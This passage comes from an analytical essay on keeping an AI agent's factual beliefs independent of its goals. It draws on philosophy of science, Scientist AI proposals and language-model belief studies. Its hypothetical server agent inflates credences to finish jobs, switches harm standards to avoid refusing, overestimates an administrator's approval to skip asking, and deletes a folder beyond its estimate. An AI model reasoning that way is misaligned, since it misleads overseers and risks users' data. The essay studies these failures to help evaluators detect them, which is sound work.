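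He does show that setting a standard takes evidence and argument, and that people can do it badly. This matters for agents because their designers may be tempted to write "refuse harmful requests" and leave the agent to work out what "harmful" means.

### Splitting "this request is harmful"

Suppose an employee asks the server agent for a colleague's login records from the past three months, saying she is investigating a security breach. The agent should split its judgment into facts and values before estimating the probability that the request is harmful. If it went straight to that probability, the number would blend the two, and nobody could tell afterwards which of them its goals had influenced. The figures in this example are invented.

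| Part of the judgment | Kind | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is she investigating a breach? | Fact | 0.9 |
| If she is, will someone use the records against the colleague for reasons unrelated to security? | Fact | 0.02 |
| If she isn't, will someone do so? | Fact | 0.5 |
| Has the colleague consented? | Fact | 0.05 |
| What counts as harm? | Standard | The company decides |

If the company counts a disclosure as harmful only when someone misuses the records in this way, the probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068. The company might instead count any disclosure without consent as harmful, because it thinks people are entitled to privacy whether or not anyone abuses their data. The probability of harm is then 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Changing the standard raises the probability from about 7 per cent to 95 per cent without changing any factual credence. This does not break the rule, because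 the two figures are probabilities of different claims.

The agent would break the rule if its goal of completing requests raised its credence that the investigation is genuine from 0.9 to 0.99. Under the misuse standard, the agent's estimate of the probability of harm would then fall to 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0248, a little over a third of what the evidence supports.

An agent could also switch from the consent standard to the misuse standard because the consent standard would require it to refuse. This satisfies prize independence, since no factual credence has changed, but the verdict still depends on the agent's goal. To prevent this, the company should set the standard before the request arrives, and the agent should apply it to convenient and inconvenient requests alike. The choice of standard may depend on values, but it should not depend on the agent's interest in finishing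 a particular job.

Alexandrova's two dangers also apply here. The colleague could reasonably object to a standard that counts sharing his records as harmless unless someone misuses them. If the agent reports only that the request is "probably harmless", the administrator may not notice that it used such a standard. If it instead reported "harmless under the misuse standard, with a probability of about 0.93", she would know what to dispute.

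The factual parts can contain value terms too. People may disagree about whether a manager who mentions late logins in a performance review has used the records "against" the colleague. The agent could ask a narrower question instead, such as whether anyone outside the security team will receive the records within six months. It can stop splitting claims when people who disagree about values would agree on what would settle the question.

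The claim "This command is safe" combines a factual question with a standard in much the same way. The factual question is how likely the command is to delete files that have no backup. The standard specifies which losses matter and how large a risk of them is tolerable.

"This is within my authority" is harder to classify, because rules and permissions create authority. But it is a fact that the administrator wrote "clean up the test server", and whether she would approve of deleting a particular database if the agent asked her is also a factual question, though the answer is uncertain. Whether approval she would give counts as approval she has given depends on the standard, and most companies would probably say it doesn't count. An agent with a job to finish could go wrong by overestimating the chance that she would approve, or by adopting a standard under which it doesn't have to ask.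 Better evidence about the administrator would correct the overestimate but not the lax standard.

### Values in assumptions and learning methods

Splitting a claim helps only if the agent can answer the factual parts without its values deciding the result. Longino's objection that values can enter through background assumptions casts doubt on whether it can. In a passage Alexandrova quotes, Longino says scientists must therefore expose their assumptions as well as their hypotheses to criticism from a variety of perspectives. She thinks a scientific community can do this if it has places for criticism, responds to it, keeps public standards and treats its members as intellectual equals.

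In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson extends this kind of objection to machine learning. Any finite set of data fits many generalisations, a problem called underdetermination. A learning program can choose between them only by relying on something the data don't supply, such as the assumption that new cases will resemble old ones, or a preference for simple patterns. These assumptions are often called learning biases or inductive biases, but "bias" here doesn't imply prejudice.

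Johnson develops two arguments from Longino's work against the idea that such assumptions could be purely epistemic. The first is that engineers who prefer a simple model to a flexible one must justify that preference, and their reasons will probably include the program's purpose and social setting. The second is that an apparently neutral preference can absorb the values of the society where people apply it. Her example is Ambien, a sleeping drug that American regulators approved in 1992. The trials ignored average differences between men's and women's metabolisms, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Two decades later, research on impaired driving found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity in a society that treated men as the standard case.

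In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), Sterkenburg replied that some of these arguments reach their conclusion too quickly. He agrees that a learning program needs assumptions beyond the data, but says it doesn't follow that values have to supply them. An engineer may adopt an assumption because she believes it is true of her subject. Sterkenburg's example is a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They designed it to detect the same small features all over the image, because a feature detector that is useful in one part is likely to be useful in others. Someone could share this belief about images without caring whether machines can read digits.

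Johnson links her arguments to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that we can't justify expecting the future to resemble the past without already assuming that it will. Sterkenburg answers that if Hume is right, no assumption of this kind has an ultimate justification, and moral or political values can't provide one either.

He adds that some general learning methods have an epistemic justification. One such method selects the model from a fixed set that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. A theorem shows that if the set is restricted enough and there are enough examples, this method will probably find a model almost as accurate as the best one in the set. The proof assumes that all the examples come independently from the same source, which isn't always true.

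Sterkenburg thinks both epistemic and non-epistemic reasons enter the design of real learning programs, so he is not defending value-free machine learning. For example, LeCun's team measured errors in a way that suited their training method, partly for practical reasons. Their training images came from mail handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York, and someone had to decide that these were representative enough. Sterkenburg largely leaves aside the argument from inductive risk.

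His account is more useful to a designer than the conclusion that everything in machine learning is value-laden, because it lets her ask what supports each assumption. The assumption behind Ambien's dosage was a factual claim, and a trial comparing men with women could have refuted it. Johnson may well be right that social values explain why nobody corrected it for so long, but correcting it took evidence.

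The server agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose it learned from engineers' folders that a folder nobody has opened for six months is usually abandoned. It will then misjudge folders that accountants open once a year to prepare a tax return. It could pick up this assumption without the goal of clearing space, but if it has that goal, a mistake that helps it reach that goal may go unnoticed for a long time. Longino's remedy works here because anyone in the accounts department could point out the problem.

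Johnson considers a narrower ideal that would keep values out of only one process, updating probabilities on a fixed set of evidence. She grants that this ideal might survive her arguments, but thinks it would implausibly limit the use of machine learning programs. Prize independence is close to this ideal, but it does not limit an agent in the way she fears, because values can still guide the agent's actions while its credences stay independent of the payoffs.

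### Predictions that affect their own truth

An agent's prediction about its own success can affect whether it succeeds, unlike the factual questions so far, whose answers don't depend on what the agent believes. Suppose an agent has to move a database to a new server. If it expects to succeed, it works through any errors and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If it doesn't expect to, it gives up at the first error and succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

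Let *c* be the agent's credence that it will succeed, and let "expecting to succeed" mean that *c* is above 0.5. Its actual chance of success is then

*f*(*c*) = 0.8 if *c* > 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise.

A credence *c* is accurate when it matches the chance it produces, that is, when *f*(*c*) = *c*. Only 0.8 and 0.2 meet this condition. An agent with a credence of 0.95 would be overconfident, because it would still succeed only 80 per cent of the time.

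Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem performative prediction. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may turn out false because it leads drivers to avoid the road. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best predictor of the outcomes that its own use produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average error when each is judged on the outcomes its own use would produce.

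Credences of 0.8 and 0.2 are both stable. We can measure the error of each by counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and squaring the difference between the credence and the outcome. The average error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 for a credence of 0.8, and it is the same for 0.2, so the agent has no reason based on accuracy to prefer one to the other.

This tie depends on the numbers. If giving up early reduced the chance of success to 5 per cent, the pessimistic credence would be 0.05 and its average error only 0.0475. An agent that cared only about accuracy would expect to fail, because near-certain failure can be predicted more accurately than likely success. The company would much rather have the database moved, so accuracy alone is a poor way to choose between self-fulfilling predictions.

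Epistemic decision theory gives another reason for caution. It treats credences as options and evaluates them by how accurate they would be, much as ordinary decision theory evaluates actions by their results. In one thought experiment, Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a nearby summerhouse can read her mind. Each of the ten will come out with probability one half if she is certain that the child in front of her is there, but all ten will come out if she is certain that the child is not there.

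If Emily believes that the child she sees is there, her best credence for each of the other ten is 0.5, for a total squared error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she denies that the child is there, her error on that belief is 1, but she can predict the other ten perfectly. Her total error falls from 2.5 to 1, yet it seems plainly irrational to deny the existence of a child she can see. Philosophers have tried several versions of the theory but dispute whether any gives the right answer in all such cases.

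Emily's case differs from the agent's because the child is there whatever she believes. To take the "bribe", she would have to accept one false belief in exchange for accuracy elsewhere. Treating even accuracy as a prize can therefore distort a belief about a plain fact. The agent would not have to believe anything false, since either credence would be accurate if the agent adopted it.

Now suppose the company says the move is urgent, and the agent's credence rises from 0.2 to 0.8. This change does not break prize independence if it comes from the agent's choice of how to work, even though the payoffs have changed and the evidence about the servers has not. The agent's chance of success is 0.8 if it persists through errors and 0.2 if it gives up, and neither estimate depends on how urgent the job is. Urgency is a good reason to persist, which is a decision about what to do. Once the agent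 has committed itself to persisting, it has new evidence about its own conduct, and this evidence supports a credence of 0.8.

This description works only if the agent can decide to persist without first becoming confident. Sometimes an expectation may affect the outcome only if the agent actually believes it, as when confidence steadies a nervous person jumping a stream. The agent would then be using a value that favours success to choose its credence directly. This conflicts with prize independence as stated, but it seems acceptable as a narrow exception. Douglas forbids the direct role because wishing does not make a claim true, but here the confidence that the wish produces changes the chance of success. The agent may use the value to choose between credences of 0.8 and 0.2, but not to raise its credence to 0.95.

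An agent could easily abuse this exception by treating any convenient optimism as self-fulfilling. Designers should allow it only where records show how often the agent succeeded under each expectation on jobs of similar difficulty. If the jobs differed in difficulty, the records might show only that the agent is confident about easy ones. Where possible, designers should avoid the problem by making the agent persist whether or not it expects to succeed. The agent should also give the administrator both conditional estimates, because an administrator told only "I have an 80 per cent chance of success" would not know that the figure depends on how the agent chooses to work.

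### Sorting an agent's claims

A designer can sort the agent's claims by what would make each one true.

| Type of claim | Examples | What values may do |
|---|---|---|
| **Under the full ban:** its truth depends neither on a contested standard nor on the agent's credence | "Someone opened this folder last month." "The backup will restore." "The administrator would approve if I asked." | They may not change the credence |
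| **To split first:** its terms depend partly on a value judgment | "This request is harmful." "This command is safe." "This is within my authority." | They may set the standard, but may not change the credences in the factual parts |
| **More than one accurate answer:** the credence affects the outcome, and more than one credence would match the chance it produces | "I will finish moving the database." | They may choose how to act, or, as a narrow exception, choose between the accurate credences |

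She can find the claims that need splitting by asking whether two people could agree on every relevant observation and still dispute the claim because their values differ. She can then ask whether each factual part would become more or less likely to be true if the agent's credence in it changed. Some claims need both steps, such as "I can move the database safely", which contains a standard of safety and a prediction that may depend on the agent's confidence.

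If the designer can't tell whether a prediction affects its own truth, she should apply the full ban. If the prediction is self-fulfilling, the ban may leave the agent too pessimistic about a job it could have finished, but someone can correct that by telling it to persist. Exempting an ordinary fact from the ban would let the agent's goals determine what it believes about, say, a backup that will fail however confident the agent is.

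Weak evidence does not put a claim in the last row either. The agent's credence does not affect whether anybody uses the folder, however incomplete the logs are.

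## Finding the agent's beliefs

To check the server agent for prize independence, an evaluator first has to find its credence. The method depends on how the agent works. Some programs store the credence under a label, while others never calculate it. A language model will state a credence when asked, but its answer may have little to do with what it does next.

### Where to look in four designs

| Design | Where an evaluator could find a credence | Main difficulty |
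|---|---|---|
| Explicit world model with a separate utility function | In the world model | Training may have mixed caution into the stored number |
| Learned action-value function | Nowhere directly, though she can sometimes work back from known rewards | The function stores likelihood and worth already combined |
| Language-model agent | In its statements, or by inference from its choices | Its statements are outputs shaped by training |
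| Predictor built apart from any actor | In the predictor's answer | The program that acts may not use the answer |

An agent is easiest to inspect when it keeps its credences in a world model and its payoffs in a separate utility function. It combines the two to choose an action, as the skater on Lake Carnegie did. An evaluator can double the penalty for lost files and check whether the agent's stored credence in "abandoned" changes.

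*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this model-based approach with model-free training, in which a system learns to predict without forming explicit hypotheses about what produces the data. Model-based programs lead in games, where programmers can supply the rules, but have generally done less well where they had to learn the model. A server agent would have to learn it, since nobody can write down the rules by which employees abandon folders. Even then, the label on a stored number is weak evidence of what the number represents. If training adjusts the number along with everything else to earn more reward, it may end up reflecting how cautious the agent should be as well as how likely the folder is to be abandoned.

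Many reinforcement learning programs, which learn from rewards by trial and error, store an action-value function rather than credences. This function estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each situation. Suppose deleting an abandoned folder earns 10 points and deleting one in use loses 90. With a credence of 0.95 that the folder is abandoned, deletion is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. But if deleting a folder in use lost only 10 points, a credence of 0.75 would give the same value, since 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. The function stores only the value 5, which is consistent with either combination of credence and loss.

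An evaluator who knows the rewards can sometimes calculate the agent's credence from its values. If deletion has a value of *v* and the rewards are 10 and −90, the credence is (*v* + 90) / 100, which is 0.95 when *v* is 5. This method fails if the agent has learned the value badly. For example, an overestimate of 12 would imply an impossible credence of 1.02. It also fails on longer jobs, where the value adds up the effects of many uncertain events. And when the company changes the penalty, the agent has to learn new values, so there is no stored credence for prize independence to apply to. The network that computes the values may still contain information about whether anyone uses the folder, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

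A language-model agent has several numbers that could be taken for its credences. The most basic are the probabilities it assigns to the next word. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, imagines a model that reads "long explanations of AI are" and assigns 0.4 to "dull", 0.3 to "fascinating" and 0.3 to "irrelevant". The 0.4 is the probability that "dull" comes next, not the probability that long explanations of AI are dull. A model could give a high probability to a false sentence because people often write it.

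An evaluator can get closer by asking "Is the folder abandoned?" and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". She can also ask for a percentage, which gives an elicited probability. Both methods still measure which answer the model is likely to produce, and training can reward answers for reasons other than their truth. Some researchers instead look inside the network for patterns of activity that track whether a statement is true. Getting a model to report what it has worked out, rather than what a person would say, is known in AI safety as the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*.

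### A predictor separate from the actor

A designer can avoid some of these problems by building a predictor that has no task to complete. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in 2025. LawZero, the research organisation he founded, has since developed the idea. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe its guiding principle as separating understanding the world from having preferences about how it unfolds.

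The predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05.

In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories that could explain the data and weights them by how simple they are and how well they fit. An inference machine then averages the theories' predictions to answer a question. This procedure defines one correct probability for each question, so Bengio and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained predictor could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. They note an exception for questions with contradictory assumptions, where the conditional probability is zero divided by zero and any answer would satisfy the training objective. They also grant that a real network would only approximate the correct answers.

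The data need preparation too, because most text records what somebody said and not what is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes labelling every record as either an observation or a communication. A direct measurement is entered as a fact. When the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data record only that the society made this claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. The predictor would likewise treat a colleague's note saying "nobody uses this folder" as evidence about the folder, and would not learn to write such notes itself.

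The most important part of the proposal for Douglas's rule is *consequence-invariance*, which means that training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor based on the effects its answers would have once people received them. This also bars engineers from choosing between saved versions of the predictor based on what happened after release. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose, then makes his forecast accurate by throwing the game.

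The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, since those effects are facts like any others. But its training does not reward an answer for having effects that somebody likes.

Consequence-invariance also rules out a kind of training that prize independence can't detect. In this training, rewards for finished jobs lead an agent to believe too readily, in every task, that folders are abandoned.

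Values matter again when somebody uses the prediction. Suppose a user asks whether a certain recipe would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would. Before releasing that figure, a surrounding program queries the predictor for how likely the release is to cause harm, compared with giving no answer. If the predictor estimates a 30 per cent chance of harm, the program withholds the 55 per cent figure. As Douglas's table prescribes, the designers' values determine what counts as harm and how much added risk is too much, but they don't change either estimate.

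The proposal also deals with predictions that affect their own truth. Bengio and colleagues require the program to release a probability only if the predictor would still give it after allowing for the effect of releasing it, or to come as close to this as possible. Sometimes several probabilities meet this condition, like the 0.8 and 0.2 for the agent moving a database. The surrounding program then chooses between them by explicit criteria. A value still selects the credence, but people can audit the criteria, which makes this a good way to confine the narrow exception to prize independence.

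So far the case for this design is theoretical. The 2026 paper sets requirements for labelling the data but provides no finished algorithm for doing so. Under its main theorem, the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and the most that training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that this product is small, but they don't measure it. They also acknowledge that their formal version of consequence-invariance is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

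Their argument doesn't address the safety of agents built around the predictor. The server agent could ask a perfectly honest predictor about the folder, receive an answer of 0.7, and delete the folder as though the answer had been 0.99. The answer shows the predictor's estimate, but the agent may have acted on a different credence. An evaluator might hope to infer that credence from the agent's choices.

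### Why choices alone don't reveal beliefs

An agent might issue the same delete command because of a sound belief, bad values or an inflated credence. Even a complete record of what the agent would choose in every situation is not enough to tell which.

To see why, take any agent that maximises expected utility with credences *p*(*s*) and utilities *u*(*a*, *s*). Pick a positive number *c*(*s*) for each state of the world. Multiply the credence in each state by its number, and divide every utility in that state by the same number:

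*p*′(*s*) = *c*(*s*) × *p*(*s*)

*u*′(*a*, *s*) = *u*(*a*, *s*) / *c*(*s*)

The numbers cancel when we calculate expected utility:

Σ *p*′(*s*) × *u*′(*a*, *s*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

Every action has the same expected utility as before, so the agent makes the same choices. The new credences must still add up to 1, but many sets of numbers *c*(*s*) meet that condition.

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to move a company's servers out of a basement that may flood. Moving them costs 4. Leaving them costs nothing if the basement stays dry and 10 if it floods. One agent has a 50 per cent credence in a flood and values these payoffs exactly as stated. Another has a credence of 10 per cent, but it counts every loss nine times as much if there is a flood, perhaps because the company would be desperately short of money that week.

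| Agent | Leave the servers | Move the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% credence, payoffs at face value | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 | 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−4) = −4 |
| 10% credence, flood payoffs nine times as large | 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 0 = −9 | 0.1 × (−36) + 0.9 × (−4) = −7.2 |

Both agents move the servers. They would also make the same choice with any other actions and payoffs, because the expected utilities in the lower row are always 1.8 times those in the upper row. If floods happen one year in ten, the first agent's credence is far too high and the second's is accurate, but no one could tell the agents apart by their choices between actions.

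Economists call utility *state-dependent* when the worth of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. According to Tsakas (2025), an agent's choices between actions identify its beliefs only if we assume that its utility does not depend on the state. He traces the problem through a literature going back to Jacques Drèze's work in 1961. Savage's method of inferring probabilities from bets and Anscombe and Aumann's method both need this assumption, which the bets alone can't confirm.

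This matters for training as well as observation. If engineers let both credences and utilities adjust, and reward only good choices, training will not select for an accurate credence of 10 per cent over an inflated one of 50 per cent.

An agent's choices still reveal its credence and values in combination. For example, it might be offered a bet that gains *r* points if the basement floods and loses 1 point if it doesn't. If its credence in a flood is *p* and it counts flood payoffs *w* times as much as others, it should accept when *p* × *w* × *r* is greater than 1 − *p*. By varying *r*, an evaluator can find the point at which the agent starts to accept, and so work out *p* × *w* / (1 − *p*). This is 1 for both agents above (0.5 × 1 / 0.5 and 0.1 × 9 / 0.9). She can't separate *p* from *w*, but she can check whether the combined figure stays the same as she changes the stakes. If it does,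 the credence has probably stayed the same too, unless a change in *w* cancelled a change in *p*.

Choices can provide evidence about whether an agent's credence is stable, but they can't establish how high it is. To find that out, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as the agent's own statement, and a reason to think that the statement and the choices express the same belief.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

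Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a language model's statements and choices fit together in this way. They asked whether one number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the model's answers to many different questions about that case.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, models read profiles of patients from an American health survey and judged whether each had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to identify those secretly assigned to be werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

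Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 outputs on every case. Three were judgments of likelihood: a numerical probability, a choice between five ranges of probability, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these decisions came with no further guidance. The remaining 12 presented four levels of stakes in three ways:

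| Framing | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
| Costs of error | Missing a sick patient is twice as costly as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

These three instructions are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected points. A bet that gains *r* points or loses 1 is worth accepting when the probability of winning is above 1 / (*r* + 1), which is one third when *r* is 2. The other levels had thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, with gains of 4, 9 and 19 points.

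The statistical model behind the test is simple. Let *z* be the inferred belief, a number between 0 and 1, and let the log-odds of a probability be the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). For each decision,

log-odds of answering yes = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The numerical probability anchors the scale, because the model assumes that a language model's stated figure equals *z* on average. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each question from one group of cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

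They did this for nine language models. For the most capable ones, a belief inferred from the likelihood judgments predicted the decisions well, and vice versa. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order (0.5 by chance). Concordance ranged from 0.8 to 0.95 for highly capable models, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse, roughly in line with their general ability. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing a more flexible relation between belief and answer, made no detectable difference.

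In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used one equation for all three framings, with the instructed threshold built in. They fitted it to two framings and two domains, then predicted decisions in the framing and domain they had left out. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. This makes it unlikely that the equation merely fits how a model responds to one kind of question.

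For the best models, the stated numerical probability was a good summary of the inferred belief. It alone achieved more than 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other available answers combined. If those answers together achieved a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability alone would achieve more than 0.86. It was a much poorer guide for weak models. An evaluator can therefore learn a lot by asking a strong model "How likely is it?", at least about questions of this kind.

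The inferred belief, *z*, also captured most of the evidence the models used in their decisions. If a model's decision to screen a patient carried information about whether the patient was ill that *z* did not contain, the model must have used evidence that *z* missed. By Smolin and Wilder's measure, the amount of such information was small in highly capable models, averaging below 5 per cent in relative terms. Khurram Yamin and colleagues, who have developed their own tests of elicited beliefs, derived the condition behind this check.

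A model could rank the patients sensibly and still screen at 20 per cent when told to screen at 10. Smolin and Wilder calculated the value of *z* at which each model was equally likely to say yes or no, and compared it with the instructed threshold for three representative models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra followed the threshold most closely, while the weaker Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B followed it less closely. Weaker models in general applied different thresholds to equivalent problems, often requiring a higher probability to say yes when the problem was framed as a bet than when the threshold was stated. The strongest models showed little of this framing effect.

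A model's belief about a case also varies from one run to another. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities stated for a case depended on which reasoning preceded them. Decisions were also easier to predict from probabilities stated after the same reasoning than from those stated after different reasoning about the same case.

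For the server agent, this means an evaluator shouldn't ask a fresh copy of the model how likely the folder is to be abandoned and assume that the copy that deleted the folder would have given the same answer. The two copies may have reached different credences from the same logs.

### Whether the payoffs moved the belief

Smolin and Wilder's results bear on prize independence, though they did not set out to test it. The evidence about a patient was the same in all 16 questions, while the payoffs changed. For the strongest models, one value of *z* predicted the answers well. It would have predicted them poorly if a prize of 19 points had made a model more confident that patients were ill, by different amounts for different patients.

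The simple equation can predict a model's choices well even if payoffs affect its beliefs in some ways. Suppose a bet that gains 2 points doubles a model's odds that the patient is ill. The bet is worth accepting when the odds are at least 1 to 2, a probability of 33.3 per cent, so the model would accept it whenever its unaffected odds were at least 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. If this happened for every patient, the equation would fit perfectly with a threshold of 20 per cent instead of 33.3 per cent, and the change in belief would not be visible. A model that kept its credence and just liked betting would produce the same result. As in the basement problem, a single number would combine a credence with a taste for particular outcomes.

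An instruction to screen above 33.3 per cent offers no prize, while the equivalent bet does. If prizes inflated the models' credences, the models should accept bets at lower probabilities than they required under a plain threshold. The weaker models tended to do the opposite, and the strongest applied nearly the same threshold in both framings. Smolin and Wilder note that reluctance to bet could be reasonable caution about risk, and that this caution might hide an inflated credence by cancelling out its effect. But the two would have to cancel out at several levels of stakes and in three unrelated domains. The simpler explanation is that the payoffs had little effect on the strongest models' beliefs.

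This is encouraging but limited evidence. The points were hypothetical, and the models' training may not have made them want a patient to be ill. An agent that has spent six hours clearing a server, after training that rewarded finished jobs, has a stronger motive to conclude that the last folder is abandoned. The study covered single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and Smolin and Wilder name longer tasks as future work. In a long task, an agent chooses which logs to read and relies on notes it wrote earlier, so its goals have many more chances to influence its beliefs. A model could also pass every test in the study with consistently wrong beliefs, since the study measures whether answers agree with each other more than whether they are true.

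### Mismatched confidence and incoherent choices

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Arka Pal and colleagues that Smolin and Wilder cite, reaches a less favourable conclusion. It argues that language models' stated confidence does not align with their actions. If that is generally true, the probability an evaluator elicits may play no part in the agent's decisions.

A mismatch between a model's stated probability and its choices can have several causes, and only some make the stated number useless. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60 per cent but refuses a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. At that probability, accepting would be worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average. The model may have a credence of 0.6 and dislike betting, or it may have reached a lower credence in the run where it refused. It may also have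 stated 60 per cent without that figure affecting its choice. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study often gave answers that seemed inconsistent in this way, yet their actions still varied systematically with the inferred belief. Their stated probabilities could be used to rank cases roughly, but not to calculate expected utility.

Pal and colleagues may therefore have reached a different conclusion partly because of which models they tested and how strict a match they required. Their paper appeared before GPT-5.6 Terra, and Smolin and Wilder found that the mismatch shrinks as models improve. An evaluator should still check each agent for the mismatch, because even a good average result is weak evidence about a particular system with tools and a goal.

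Goldstein argues that language models will always make some incoherent forecasts and choices, however capable they become, because of how they produce text. A model assigns probabilities to words, then either takes the most likely word or draws one at random according to those probabilities.

In one of his examples, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether *A* is true, 0.4 when asked whether *B* is true, and 0.8 when asked whether *A* or *B* is true. These probabilities are coherent if *A* and *B* can't both be true. For instance, *A* could be "the folder belongs to accounts" and *B* could be "the folder belongs to the legal team". But a model that always gives the most likely answer will say that the folder doesn't belong to accounts, that it doesn't belong to the legal team, and that it belongs to one of them. If the model instead samples each answer from these probabilities,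 it will produce this contradiction with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288.

Goldstein argues that asking the model for percentages doesn't avoid the problem, because it then outputs whichever percentage is likely to follow the question. He concludes that its forecasts must violate the laws of probability. Somebody could exploit this with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the model would accept one by one but that together guarantee it a loss.

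He reaches a similar conclusion about actions. The following case is not his, but it shows how a preference can go round in a circle. Suppose a model finds three rankings equally plausible for a folder, from best to worst:

1. Archive, delete, leave
2. Delete, leave, archive
3. Leave, archive, delete

Archiving beats deleting in two of the three rankings, deleting beats leaving in two, and leaving beats archiving in two. A model that gives the most likely answer to each comparison will therefore prefer archiving to deleting, deleting to leaving, and leaving to archiving. Someone could take its money indefinitely by charging it a small fee for every switch. An agent that maximised expected utility would not have these preferences. Goldstein thinks the model has them because finding the most likely description of an action differs from finding the action with the highest expected value.

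If Goldstein is right, a language-model agent's delete command might not come from any credence and payoffs. It would then make little sense to ask whether a goal had distorted the credence behind the command. Goldstein extends the point to numbers found inside the network. Even if they obey the laws of probability, he says, they don't function as beliefs, because they don't combine with desires to produce a value for each action.

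His argument depends on two assumptions, which he examines. The first is that an ideally rational model's word probabilities would reflect the meaning of the sentences, so that "yes" to a question is exactly as likely as "no" to its opposite. The second is that the model remains uncertain about claims concerning likelihoods and preferences. The second assumption is doubtful for a model that reasons before it answers, as all of Smolin and Wilder's prompts asked. After working through the access logs, the model may give nearly all its probability to a single figure, and then choosing the most likely figure introduces hardly any incoherence. The remaining uncertainty shows up as variation between runs, because the model might have reasoned differently.

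Even where Goldstein's argument holds, it rules out only perfect coherence. People's preferences also go in circles sometimes, and we can still usually predict what they will do from what they believe and want. A single inferred number predicted strong models' answers well, so those models contain something that a goal could distort, whether or not philosophers would call it a belief.

Goldstein also acknowledges that his results apply mainly when someone questions a model in separate conversations. Within one conversation the model can read its earlier answers and keep later ones consistent with them. He suggests that we might then treat the model as an agent during that conversation, and that this agent is gone once another conversation replaces it. Smolin and Wilder's results on repeated reasoning fit this suggestion fairly well, although they found that separate runs of a model also have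 much in common.

An evaluator should therefore ask for the server agent's credence after the agent has read the logs, in the same run in which it will decide about the folder. If the agent continues a long job in a new conversation, from a summary that leaves out its credence, the evaluator has to ask again before the agent deletes anything.

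## Letting values set the threshold for action

The server agent's credence is how likely it thinks it is that the folder is abandoned. The agent still has to decide whether that is likely enough to justify deleting the folder. Its values belong in this decision, and a short calculation shows how they affect it.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *c* be the agent's credence in a claim. Acting on the claim gains *G* if the claim is true and loses *L* if it is false. Both are measured against refraining, which therefore counts as 0. The expected value of acting is

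*c* × *G* − (1 − *c*) × *L*

This is above zero when *c* × (*L* + *G*) is greater than *L*, so the agent should act when

*c* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*. If shipping faulty belt buckles would cost twice what shipping sound ones would earn, Rudner's inspector needs a credence above two thirds. If releasing a toxic drug would be 10,000 times as bad as releasing a safe one would be good, she needs a credence above about 0.9999.

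A designer can easily get *G* and *L* wrong by forgetting the harm that refraining would do. Suppose deleting an abandoned folder gains 1 and deleting one in use loses 99, so the threshold is 0.99. Then the server fills up and will crash tonight unless the agent deletes the folder, and a crash loses 50. Refraining now loses 50 whether or not anybody uses the folder, so *G* rises to 51, *L* falls to 49 and the threshold drops to 0.49.

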